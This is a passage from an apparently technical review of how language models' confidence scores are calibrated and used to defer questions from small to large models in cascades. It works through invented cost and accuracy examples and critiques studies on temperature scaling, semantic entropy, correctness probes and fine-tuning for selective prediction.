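The token probabilities, by contrast, were hardly ever tied, and their area was the same with either method. Exact saturation is therefore not universal among instruction-tuned models, and a developer can check for it by counting the distinct scores. Despite having fewer ties, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.623, compared with 0.661 for the stated percentages. The lower figure is within the range that Plaut and colleagues found for models of similar accuracy, and it means that a threshold on the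 token probabilities would separate correct answers from incorrect ones poorly.

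## Tests of deferral to a stronger model

A system that defers instead of abstaining still answers rejected questions, but at a higher price. A two-model cascade pays for a small model's answer to every question and a large model's answer to each question on which the small model's confidence is below the threshold. If those answers cost $c_S$ and $c_L$, and the system defers a share $r$ of the questions, the average cost per question is $c_S + r\,c_L$. When Zellinger and Thomson ran their tests, Llama 3.1 405B typically cost 15 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. At that ratio, a cascade is cheaper than using the large model alone if it defers fewer than 14 out of every 15 questions.

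### A cascade on 1,000 questions

Suppose an answer costs 1 cent from the small model and 15 cents from the large one, and the two models perform as follows on 1,000 questions. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Small model's confidence | Questions | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.98 | 150 | 60 | 105 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 250 | 170 | 210 |
| 0.99 or above | 600 | 540 | 560 |

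A small change in the threshold then has a large effect:

| System | Deferred | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0 | $10.00 | 230 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.98 | 150 | $32.50 | 185 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 400 | $70.00 | 145 |
| Large model alone | – | $150.00 | 125 |

Moving the threshold from 0.98 to 0.99 sends 250 more questions to the large model and more than doubles the cost, while errors fall by 40. Each error avoided costs 50 cents for the first 150 deferrals and 94 cents for the next 250. Deferring the last 600 would cost $4.50 per error avoided. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) derives the general rule that, at the best threshold, the large model's expected advantage on questions with that confidence is worth exactly what the model costs to use.

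The benefit comes from the ranking, since deferring 400 questions at random would result in about 188 errors instead of 145. The large model gets 79% of the deferred questions right, compared with 87.5% of the whole set, because the deferred questions are harder when the ranking is good. The scores also need enough distinct values to allow a choice of thresholds, because the system has to either defer or keep all answers with the same score.

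Calibration affects how well an operator can predict the system's error rate, but not which questions the system defers at a given rate. At a threshold of 0.99, the small model keeps 600 answers, which implies at most 6 errors, but it makes 60. An operator who relied on the raw probabilities would underestimate the error rate at least tenfold and see little reason to pay for more deferrals.

### Calibrating probabilities that pile up near one

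Zellinger and Thomson designed their method for this problem. They tested nine instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, fitting the method on about 300 labelled questions per benchmark and usually testing it on 1,000. GPT-4o mini returned exact certainty even more often on TriviaQA (76.2% of questions) than on MMLU (45.7%). The larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7% of MMLU questions but on less than 5% of questions in every other benchmark.

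They convert each raw probability $p$ into an estimate $\phi$ of the chance that the answer is right, using logistic regression on the transformed value described earlier:

$$\xi = \log\frac{1}{1-p}, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\xi)}}$$

The regression fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to the labelled questions. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, so without the transformation the regression can hardly treat them differently. The transformation maps them to 4.6 and 9.2. When the logit gap between two options is large, $\xi$ nearly equals it, so the method resembles temperature scaling with an extra constant. This constant can lower every confidence by a similar amount on the logit scale, which a temperature can't do.

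For open-ended questions, the confidence score is a version of P(True), which can also cluster near zero. The formula for probabilities below one half is printed as $\log(1/p)$. This gives 0.01 the same value as 0.99, so a minus sign is probably missing.

Zellinger and Thomson report that the transformation lowered the ECE by 28.2% on average, compared with logistic regression on the raw probabilities. The benefit may be larger, because that figure comes from a summary row in their table that doesn't match the individual results, and the 54 individual changes average to a reduction of about 37%. The ECE fell in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, it fell from 14.8% to 4.7%. Neither the multiple-choice transformation nor the regression improves the ranking, because both preserve the order of the answers (as long as $b$ is positive).

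To predict a cascade's error rate, they also need to know how often each confidence occurs. A smooth curve can't describe a model that gives the same top score to almost half of its answers. They therefore put a point mass, a lump of probability on a single value, at each end of the scale, and count answers to find its size. A mixture of two beta distributions, which are flexible curves on a fixed interval, covers the values in between. For a two-model cascade with threshold $\tau$, the predicted error rate is

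$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_S\,\mathbb{1}\{\phi_S > \tau\}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_L\,\mathbb{1}\{\phi_S \le \tau\}\big]$$

In the invented example, the 600 accepted answers contribute 0.54 to accuracy and the 400 deferred ones contribute 0.315, which leaves an error rate of 14.5%. The last term depends on how the two models' confidences vary together, which is modeled with a copula, a formula that links two distributions. This copula has one adjustable number per pair of models, so it needs little data. The thresholds that minimize error plus a chosen multiple of cost can then be computed.

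This method was compared with Bayesian optimization, a general-purpose search, on all 26 cascades that can be built from five Llama models. For cascades of three or more models, the method's area under the curve of error against cost was 4.3% lower on average than that of Bayesian optimization. This is roughly like reducing an error rate of 20% to 19.1% at the same cost. With 30 or fewer labelled questions, the reduction was 10.2%. Compared with an exhaustive grid of thresholds, the corresponding reductions were 2.0% and 5.6%. For two-model cascades, the method was generally no better than either alternative.

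These tests don't show how well the method handles saturation. The Llama models returned exact certainty on at most 0.5% of questions in any benchmark, so the point masses made almost no difference. With GPT-4o mini as the small model, ties at the top score would limit the choice of thresholds, even if the method predicted the error rate accurately.

### Which confidence score works best

Bouchard compared nine confidence scores on a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. For each of 500 budgets, he searched for the cascade that did best on half of the questions and then tested it on the other half. He repeated this with 50 random splits. The table covers five of the nine scores and shows how many percentage points of accuracy a cascade of at most two models gained over the best single model at the same budget. MATH contains competition problems, SimpleQA short factual questions,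 and LiveCodeBench programming tasks.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy, reversed | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Least probable token | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Correctness predicted from token scores | 3.9 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Correctness predicted from the text | 2.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Benefit of deferral predicted from the text | 2.3 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

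Average token entropy, which requires no training, gained 5.5 points across the five benchmarks, compared with 5.6 for the best trained score. Token probabilities from instruction-tuned models can therefore be useful for deferral, even though their AUROCs were modest. For the small model in the selected pairs, AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, including those of the two scores trained to predict correctness. The test conditions were favorable, because Bouchard fitted the thresholds to unrounded scores on at least 500 labelled questions.

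Allowing more than two models in a cascade rarely helped. In 118 of 135 comparisons, average test accuracy was no higher than with at most two, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. This limits the practical value of Zellinger and Thomson's threshold method, whose advantage appeared in cascades of three or more models.

Bouchard also explains why a score that detects the small model's errors can still be poor at choosing which questions to defer. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ be the two models' accuracies. Let $A_S$ be the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own correctness, and $A_L$ the AUROC of that same confidence for the large model's correctness. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy over random deferral is

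$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S-\tfrac12\right) - \pi_L(1-\pi_L)\left(A_L-\tfrac12\right)$$

With the accuracies from the invented example (77% and 87.5%) and $A_S = 0.75$, the gain is 3.3 points if $A_L$ is 0.6 but only 0.6 points if $A_L$ is 0.85. In the second case, low confidence mostly marks questions that are hard for both models, and deferring a question adds cost without improving accuracy if the large model also gets it wrong.

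Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all predicted the model's own correctness with an AUROC of about 0.90. He varied how much each score depended on general difficulty, which he measured by how many of the other seven models got the question wrong. With no such dependence, the average gain over random deferral at the first stage was 4.5 points on MMLU and 3.9 on MATH. With the most dependence the construction allowed, the gains were 1.4 and −1.1, so a score that detects errors very well can still do worse than random deferral.

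### When low confidence only marks hard questions

An obvious check is whether a confidence score does better than a simple measure of how hard the question looks. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, write that they know of no earlier study of cascades that included this check. They tested pairs of small and large Gemma models on two sets of mathematics problems. The first was 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, run twice, whose difficulty they controlled through the number of digits and operations. The second was 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The small model answered each problem ten times.

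One AUROC measures how well a score predicts that the small model was wrong. Another measures how well it predicts that deferral would help, meaning that the small model was wrong and the large one right. Token confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in one sampled answer.

| Signal | Small model wrong, arithmetic | Deferral helps, arithmetic | Small model wrong, GSM8K | Deferral helps, GSM8K |
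|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.431, 0.433 | 0.413, 0.381 | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.830, 0.867 | 0.613, 0.666 | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.839, 0.830 | 0.563, 0.559 | 0.649 | 0.522 |

On the arithmetic problems, token confidence scored below 0.5 in all four cases, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. None of the four results is statistically significant by itself. They also aren't independent, because they come from the same 96 problems and the same pair of models, and only two of the small model's 96 results changed between runs. This undercuts the argument by Pishehvar and colleagues that four independent measurements are unlikely to agree by chance. The inversion is plausible but not well established.

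Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that length could cause it. Harder problems need more written steps, and most tokens in those steps are easy to predict. Suppose a short calculation has 20 tokens, including one digit with a probability of 0.5, and a long one has 200 tokens, including four such digits. If every other token has a probability of 1, the average log-probabilities are −0.035 and −0.014. The long calculation looks more confident, although its chance of having all the uncertain digits right is 6%, compared with 50% for the short one. They didn't test this explanation.

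The sampling filters may also have affected the measurement. The researchers sampled with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50, and computed the log-probabilities with a Transformers function that programmers normally apply to the processed `scores`. If they also used the processed scores, the filters would have hidden many cases of slight uncertainty, though this wouldn't by itself reverse the ranking.

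The difficulty baseline matters most for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 or more on the arithmetic problems, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations did equally well. A few lines of code can extract both numbers from the question without running any model, so a company choosing what to deploy would waste money on the ten samples for such problems.

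Semantic entropy may still have detected something besides difficulty, even with equal AUROCs, since two signals can make the same number of mistakes on different questions. The rank correlation between entropy and difficulty was 0.657, so entropy could contain other information. Measuring the AUROC of entropy separately within each level of difficulty would show whether it does.

A plain difficulty score is also a weak baseline for predicting whether deferral helps. Easy questions don't need the large model and it can't answer the hardest ones, so deferral helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore added a second version of the baseline, which scores each question by the share of other equally difficult questions on which deferral helped. If there are too few of these, it uses the eight questions nearest in difficulty. They recommend comparing a signal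 with whichever version does better.

On GSM8K, semantic entropy beat both versions by at least 0.21 on each target. Token confidence only tied with difficulty at predicting the small model's errors. Difficulty here means the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which isn't known in advance and may have little to do with how hard the question looks. A classifier trained on the words of the question would be a stricter baseline. In Wagner's study, such a classifier explained much of an apparently excellent result.

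Truncated responses may also have affected the GSM8K result. The large model, with 12 billion parameters, got only 48.4% right, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 84.3% in Zellinger and Thomson's tests. Pishehvar and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens and took its last number as the answer. If many responses were cut off, their last numbers would have varied from sample to sample, and semantic entropy would have been high for unfinished responses as well as uncertain ones.

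Sampling also adds to the cost. If the small model answers $k$ times and a large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times as much as one small-model answer, a cascade saves money only when

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples and 56% of questions deferred, $\gamma$ must be at least 23 for the cascade to use less compute than the large model alone. Judging by parameter counts, $\gamma$ was only about 12 for this pair, so the cascade used 39% more. Five samples worked nearly as well and brought compute just below that of the large model. By the same estimate, Mudgal's HellaSwag cascade, with five samples and 80% deferral, also used more compute than its larger model alone. Token confidence requires only one answer, so it can be the better choice even when its ranking is weaker.

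### Training the small model to doubt its errors

Another option is to change the small model so that its token probabilities rank answers better. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, propose a fine-tuning loss called Gatekeeper for this purpose. For a model that chooses among a fixed set of options, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\alpha\sum_{\text{right}} -\ln p_i(y_i) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{wrong}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \mathcal{U})\right]$$

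where $\mathcal{U}$ gives every option the same probability. When the model's top choice is right, the loss pushes its probability toward one. When it is wrong, the loss pushes the whole distribution toward uniform, which raises the entropy. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

A two-option example shows how this affects confidence. Suppose the model can recognize a group of similar questions but can't distinguish the questions within it, and its top choice is right with frequency $q$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

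$$d\,p = \frac{\alpha\,q}{(1-\alpha)(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence and $d$ is the logit gap. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best confidence is 0.85 for a group with 60% accuracy and 0.9999 for one with 90%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two values are 0.57 and 0.78. Neither setting is calibrated, but both put the groups in the right order, and the lower $\alpha$ keeps both confidences well away from one.

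For generated text, Gatekeeper applies the same loss to every token and counts a token as wrong if it differs from the one in the reference answer. This penalizes confidence in a correct answer with different wording, so the method is better suited to short answers than to long ones.

Rabanser and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on ARC, MMLU and GSM8K, then applied Gatekeeper to the smaller one. They used average token entropy to decide which questions to defer. Lower values of $\alpha$ improved deferral but made the small model less accurate, while higher values preserved its accuracy but hardly improved the separation between right and wrong answers. Telling the model to respond with low confidence when uncertain, or to answer "N", didn't reliably help.

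The deferral score is the share of the possible improvement over random deferral that a system achieves, where 1 is perfect. Gatekeeper reportedly improved on the untuned model's score by a factor of 7 on ARC-Easy and 10 on ARC-Challenge. Since the score can't exceed 1, the untuned model can have scored at most about 0.14 and 0.10. Its token entropy was therefore barely better than chance for deciding when to defer, so a small absolute gain could produce a large multiple.

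A better deferral score doesn't guarantee a better cascade, because the measure adjusts for the small model's accuracy. If the small model has accuracy $p_S$, the large one $p_L$, and the deferral score is $s$, the cascade's accuracy averaged over all deferral rates is

$$\frac{p_S+p_L}{2} + \frac{s\,p_S\,(p_L-p_S)}{2}$$

As an invented example, suppose the large model is right 80% of the time, and training raises $s$ from 0.1 to 0.7 but lowers the small model's accuracy from 60% to 50%. The cascade's average accuracy falls from 70.6% to 70.3%. Anyone using Gatekeeper should therefore choose $\alpha$ by the accuracy of the whole cascade at the deferral rate they can support.

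## Trials of remedies

Gatekeeper retrains the model, which is worthwhile only if the model's confidence ranks answers badly. If the ranking is good but the confidence values are too high, dividing the logits by a constant will correct them. If the model's probabilities contain a useful ranking that the final score doesn't preserve, the score needs to be computed differently. The table lists the main remedies in that order.

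| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Logits or unrounded log-probabilities, labelled questions | None per question | Bad ranking, ties |
| Temperature fitted to a base model | As above, with a base model instead of labels | One base-model run per fitting question | Bad ranking, ties |
| Presenting the answer as the user's | Text, plus token probabilities for P(True) | One more call | Possibly bad ranking (untested) |
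| Weighting the digits of a stated percentage | Probabilities of the digit tokens | None beyond asking for the percentage | Bad ranking |
| Semantic entropy | Text | Several answers and a comparison of their meanings | Errors that every sample repeats |
| Correctness probe | Internal activations, labelled questions | Very little per question | Questions unlike the training set |
| Training for selective prediction | The weights, questions with checkable answers | A training run | Errors the model can't predict |

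### Temperature scaling

To fit a temperature, an engineer runs the model on $n$ questions with known answers and picks the $T$ with the lowest average log loss:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

where $z_i$ are the logits for question $i$ and $y_i$ is the right option.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions with only two logit gaps. On half of the questions the gap is 4 and the model is right 70% of the time. On the other half the gap is 12 and it is right 90% of the time. The raw confidences are 0.982 and 0.999994, and the ECE is 0.19. Matching the accuracies would require gaps of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and therefore temperatures of 4.7 and 5.5. The single temperature that minimizes log loss is 5.3, which gives confidences of 0.68 and 0.91 and lowers the ECE to about 0.01.

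Before temperature scaling, a threshold of 0.9 accepted every answer. After scaling, it accepts only the more confident half, but a threshold of 0.99 on the raw confidences would have made the same selection. With two options the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, which rises with the logit gap $d$ at any temperature $T$, so scaling doesn't change how the questions are ranked.

With four options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose that on one question the second-best option's logit is 10 below the best and the other two are 30 below, while on another question all three are 12 below. The raw confidences are 0.99995 and 0.99998, so the second question ranks higher. At a temperature of 5 they become 0.88 and 0.79, and the first question ranks higher. This happens because raising the temperature gives more weight to the distant options, which together can outweigh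 a single closer one. Neither ranking is right in general, so a developer who scales a model's confidences should measure the AUROC again afterwards.

Temperature scaling can't separate answers whose confidence a program has stored as exactly 1.0. A program that has only probabilities can apply a temperature by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and dividing by their sum, but one to any power is one and zero to any positive power is zero. The method works only if the program also kept the second-ranked option's value. With $k$ options, no temperature can bring the confidence in the chosen answer below $1/k$. If a common misconception leads a model to get only 30% of a group of two-option questions right, its confidence on them will still be at least 50%.

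Kadavath and colleagues found, in what they call a quick experiment, that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed an early RLHF model's calibration on three different evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could undo. Later models have needed much higher temperatures, up to 7.24 for Gemma 4 31B, and the best value for that model also varied with the prompt and the type of question. A developer should therefore fit the temperature, or Zellinger and Thomson's logistic regression, on the kind of question the system will face, with the prompt it will use.

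### Using a base model instead of labels

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine. Since base models tend to be calibrated, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's probabilities in place of labels. The method runs the base and tuned models on unlabelled questions and chooses the tuned model's temperature to minimise the KL divergence between their probabilities.

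Fitting the tuned model's temperature to match the base model's confidence on all the questions makes the tuned model underconfident. When the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence estimates how likely its own answer is to be right, not the tuned model's. On a two-option question, the base model might give the tuned model's choice a probability of 0.3. The tuned model's confidence in its choice can't fall below 0.5, so the closest match is 0.5, at an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but it holds in general only for two. With more options, a finite temperature fits best if the base model's favorite is a close second for the tuned model.

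Their solution, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), drops every question on which the models disagree. The table shows ECE on MMLU in percentage points, averaged over the 57 subjects, each with its own temperature.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from labels | Temperature from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 16.2 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
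| Llama 3 70B | 12.9 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

A method without labels could beat one with labels because the fitting sets were small and a base model's probability of 0.7 gives more information about a question than a single right-or-wrong label. The remaining error may be largely noise. Many MMLU subjects have only 100 to 200 test questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of several points by chance.

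DACA can work with a base model other than the one the developers tuned. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using Gemma 3 12B's base version reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 points, and using two other small base models reduced it to about 8. DACA also worked on three successive checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B from the research institute Ai2. Their uncorrected ECE on MedMCQA was 14.9 points after SFT, 25.1 after DPO and 25.2 after RLVR, which adds to the evidence that DPO can harm calibration more than the stages before and after it. DACA reduced all three to between 4.6 and 6.0.

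Dropping the questions on which the two models disagree introduces another error. Agreement is some evidence that the models are right, so the base model's confidence is probably too low on the remaining questions, and the fitted temperature is too high for them. But the tuned model is probably right less often on the questions that DACA dropped, and these need a higher temperature, so the two errors partly cancel. A more serious risk is a task on which the base model is badly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found this when models wrote out their reasoning, so the method suits questions that the model answers directly.

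Luo and colleagues also report that DACA helps selective prediction, because the accepted answers were more accurate at every threshold they tried, up to 0.95. This improvement follows from the change of scale. In the two-gap example, scaling raised the accuracy of answers above the 0.9 threshold from 80% to 90%, but only by rejecting half of the questions. A fair test would compare accuracies at equal coverage, where changing the temperature can make almost no difference.

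### Presenting the answer as the user's

The way a program asks a model for its confidence can make the stated confidence too high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are more confident in answers that the chat template marks as their own. In their proposed remedy, after the model answers, the program sends a single user message that contains the question, the answer and a request for the model's confidence. The method needs one more call and no training.

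Moving the answer out of the assistant's turn lowered the ECE on MMLU by an average of 9.8 points for P(True), 17.9 for percentages and 26.1 for the verbal scale. The reductions ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B with P(True) to 43.6 for Qwen3 30B with the verbal scale. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE fell by only about 2 points with either percentages or the verbal scale.

Most of this improvement seems to come from a general drop in confidence. With percentages and the verbal scale, average confidence fell by almost exactly as much as the ECE. Subtracting a constant from every confidence score would have had a similar effect. The test also favors low confidence, because it covers all four options of each question, and a model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero.

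A deployed system measures confidence only in the answer the model chose, and the tuned models chose correctly 58% to 83% of the time in the same researchers' earlier MMLU test. Lowering confidence by 27 points, as happened on the verbal scale, could make some models underconfident in those answers. Comparing the AUROC for the chosen answers under both framings would show whether the method also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

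### Weighting the digits of a stated percentage

When a model writes "95%", the program usually keeps the number and discards the probabilities of the digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate an average:

$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit after the 9 is certain to be 5. The score is $86 + 5 = 91$. This is an approximation because the program has units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit that the model actually wrote. If the model would have written "80" after choosing 8, the true average is 89. The formula also cannot represent an answer of 100.

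For Qwen3-32B on the SST-2 film reviews, the number of distinct confidences rose from 8 to 630, and the share of answers a system had to reject to get at least 98% accuracy fell from 39.7% to 28.1%. Asking for a percentage made each query 1.7 times as expensive as asking for the label alone, and the method adds nothing to that cost. Averaging the percentages from four samples cost 6.8 times as much as asking for the label alone and gave almost the same area under the accuracy–rejection curve (0.734 compared with 0.736, with steps).

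The ranking of the answers hardly improved. Averaged over four datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and the ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.234. On SST-2, the digit probabilities did no better than rejecting tied answers at random. Judging by the published percentages, the tied group between 23.6% and 39.7% rejection had 140 answers, about 7 of them wrong. Rejecting 24 of these at random would bring the expected accuracy to 98%, with about 26% of all answers rejected. A company may still prefer a rule that treats the same question the same way every time.

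### Stated confidence in 2023 and since

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) started much of the enthusiasm for verbalized confidence with *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five chat models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and found that stated confidences were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, helped most. The table shows the results on SciQ. The area is the average accuracy of the accepted answers over all levels of coverage, so higher is better.

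| Model | ECE, sampled share | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | Area, sampled share | Area, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

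Using four guesses greatly improved calibration in every case, but the area fell for four of the five models. Some of that drop may come from lower accuracy rather than worse ranking, since the area reflects both. Either way, better calibration didn't make these models better at choosing which questions to answer.

Most of these services didn't provide softmax probabilities, so for the comparison Tian and colleagues drew ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. When all ten match, the share is exactly 1, which no temperature can lower. This probably explains why temperature scaling reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ only from 0.256 to 0.180 for the sampled share, but from 0.234 to 0.084 for single stated percentages.

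When Luo and colleagues compared stated confidences with the probabilities of the option letters, the advantage of stated confidences mostly disappeared. On MMLU, asking for a percentage gave a slightly higher ECE than the letter probabilities for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and a much higher one for Yi-1.5 34B (27 points compared with 16). It gave a lower ECE only for Llama 3 70B, by less than 2 points.

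Another problem is that stated confidences take very few values. In 2026, *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no tasks and found that their stated confidences allowed between 1 and 13 possible thresholds. GPT-5 nano's allowed only one on each set. The study also finds that stated confidences rank cases well, but it measures how well they separate "yes" cases from "no" cases after conversion to a probability of "yes", which doesn't establish that they separate right answers from wrong ones.

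Asking ten questions about each case and combining the replies with logistic regression produced up to 282 thresholds. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using ten paraphrases of the prompt also raised Llama 3.1 8B's ranking score from 0.80 to 0.95. Combining replies could lower the scores of stronger models. GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 0.98 to 0.77 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when ten hand-written sub-questions replaced its single stated confidence.

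Some models express nearly the same confidence in every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 models on 524 reasoning and judgment tasks. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and then whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew (94.3% and 94.4%). Its AUROC was 0.52, the same as that of a Qwen reasoning model that kept 99% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.72. These estimates are imprecise because the best models made few errors (only about 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

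DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031, almost a perfect inversion. It kept 18% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right, while 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. Cacioli warns that a system relying on this signal would select the errors. But reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.969, far above any other model in the test. The model evidently distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and most likely either the model or the program reading its replies swapped the options. A few dozen labelled questions would reveal such a reversal before deployment. The result comes from one set of tasks and one way of asking for confidence, so it may not apply to percentages or token probabilities.

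### Comparing several answers

Sampling several answers to the same question can expose a model's uncertainty if the answers differ, even when the model is highly confident in each one. To compute semantic entropy, Phillips and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. The method needs only the text of the answers, but in a cascade the extra samples can take more computation than they save.

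Semantic entropy misses an error that every sample repeats and can miss one that nearly every sample repeats. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples and Canberra in one. The paper's method groups answers by meaning, but each answer belongs partly to every group, depending on how similar the meanings are. The Sydney group gets a weight of 0.87 and the Canberra group 0.13, which gives an entropy of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cut-off, chosen on labelled questions, is 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney".

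To prevent this, they multiply the odds $u/(1-u)$ of the entropy $u$ by a factor $\lambda$ of 1 or more:

$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1+(\lambda-1)u}$$

The factor is larger when the main group is small or its answers vary in meaning. Here it is about 1.3, which raises the score to 0.62, so the system abstains. But the correction cannot raise the score when every sample repeats the same error. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", $u$ would be zero, and so would $\hat u$, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

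The weights in the example are also hard to reproduce from the published formula. The formula compares the meanings of answers by the cosine of the angle between their numerical representations, and a weight of 0.87 would require a cosine of about −0.92. Answers to the same question normally have a much higher cosine. Even at a cosine of zero, the weights would be 0.63 and 0.37, and the score would be 0.95. The score would then be zero when all the samples agree and close to one otherwise, leaving few useful thresholds in between. Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. Phillips and colleagues also measured 0.88 on TriviaQA for plain semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 3B, though the two studies may not be directly comparable.

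### Predicting errors from internal activations

A correctness probe can detect some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. It is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as it reads the question and predicts whether its answer will be right. Phillips and colleagues trained theirs by logistic regression on labelled answers, and then fitted a second regression that combined the probe's prediction with an entropy score. The table gives the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA, how far it was above or below that of semantic entropy, and the rank correlation between the two signals:

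| Model | Probe's AUROC | Compared with semantic entropy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | +0.044 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | −0.071 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | no difference | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | −0.073 | 0.50 |

Neither signal is better for every model, and the modest correlations between them suggest that each contains information the other lacks. Among the Qwen answers with zero semantic entropy, the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Averaged over the four models, the combined score improved the AUROC on all three datasets and usually improved the trade-off between risk and coverage. The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest set, where adding the probe didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets.

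Phillips and colleagues write that the gains require only one run of the model. This is true when the probe is combined with the average log-probability, but semantic entropy still requires sampling several answers. They also trained the second regression on the same questions as the probe, which makes the probe look somewhat more reliable than it is on new questions. Because this probe uses only the question, it gives the same score to right and wrong answers sampled for that question.

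Probes can fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model, with an added output, to predict whether it knew the answers to trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108. A company that trains a probe on one product's questions therefore needs labels for another product's questions before using the probe there.

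### Rewarding a useful ranking

Developers who can retrain the model can reward the ranking itself. Label smoothing and calibration-aware RLVR both aim at calibration. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, instead build a reward from the area under the risk–coverage curve. Their method, RLSR, asks the model to state a confidence with each answer, then ranks all $N$ answers in a training batch from the least to the most confident. The answer at rank $r$ gets the weight

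$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

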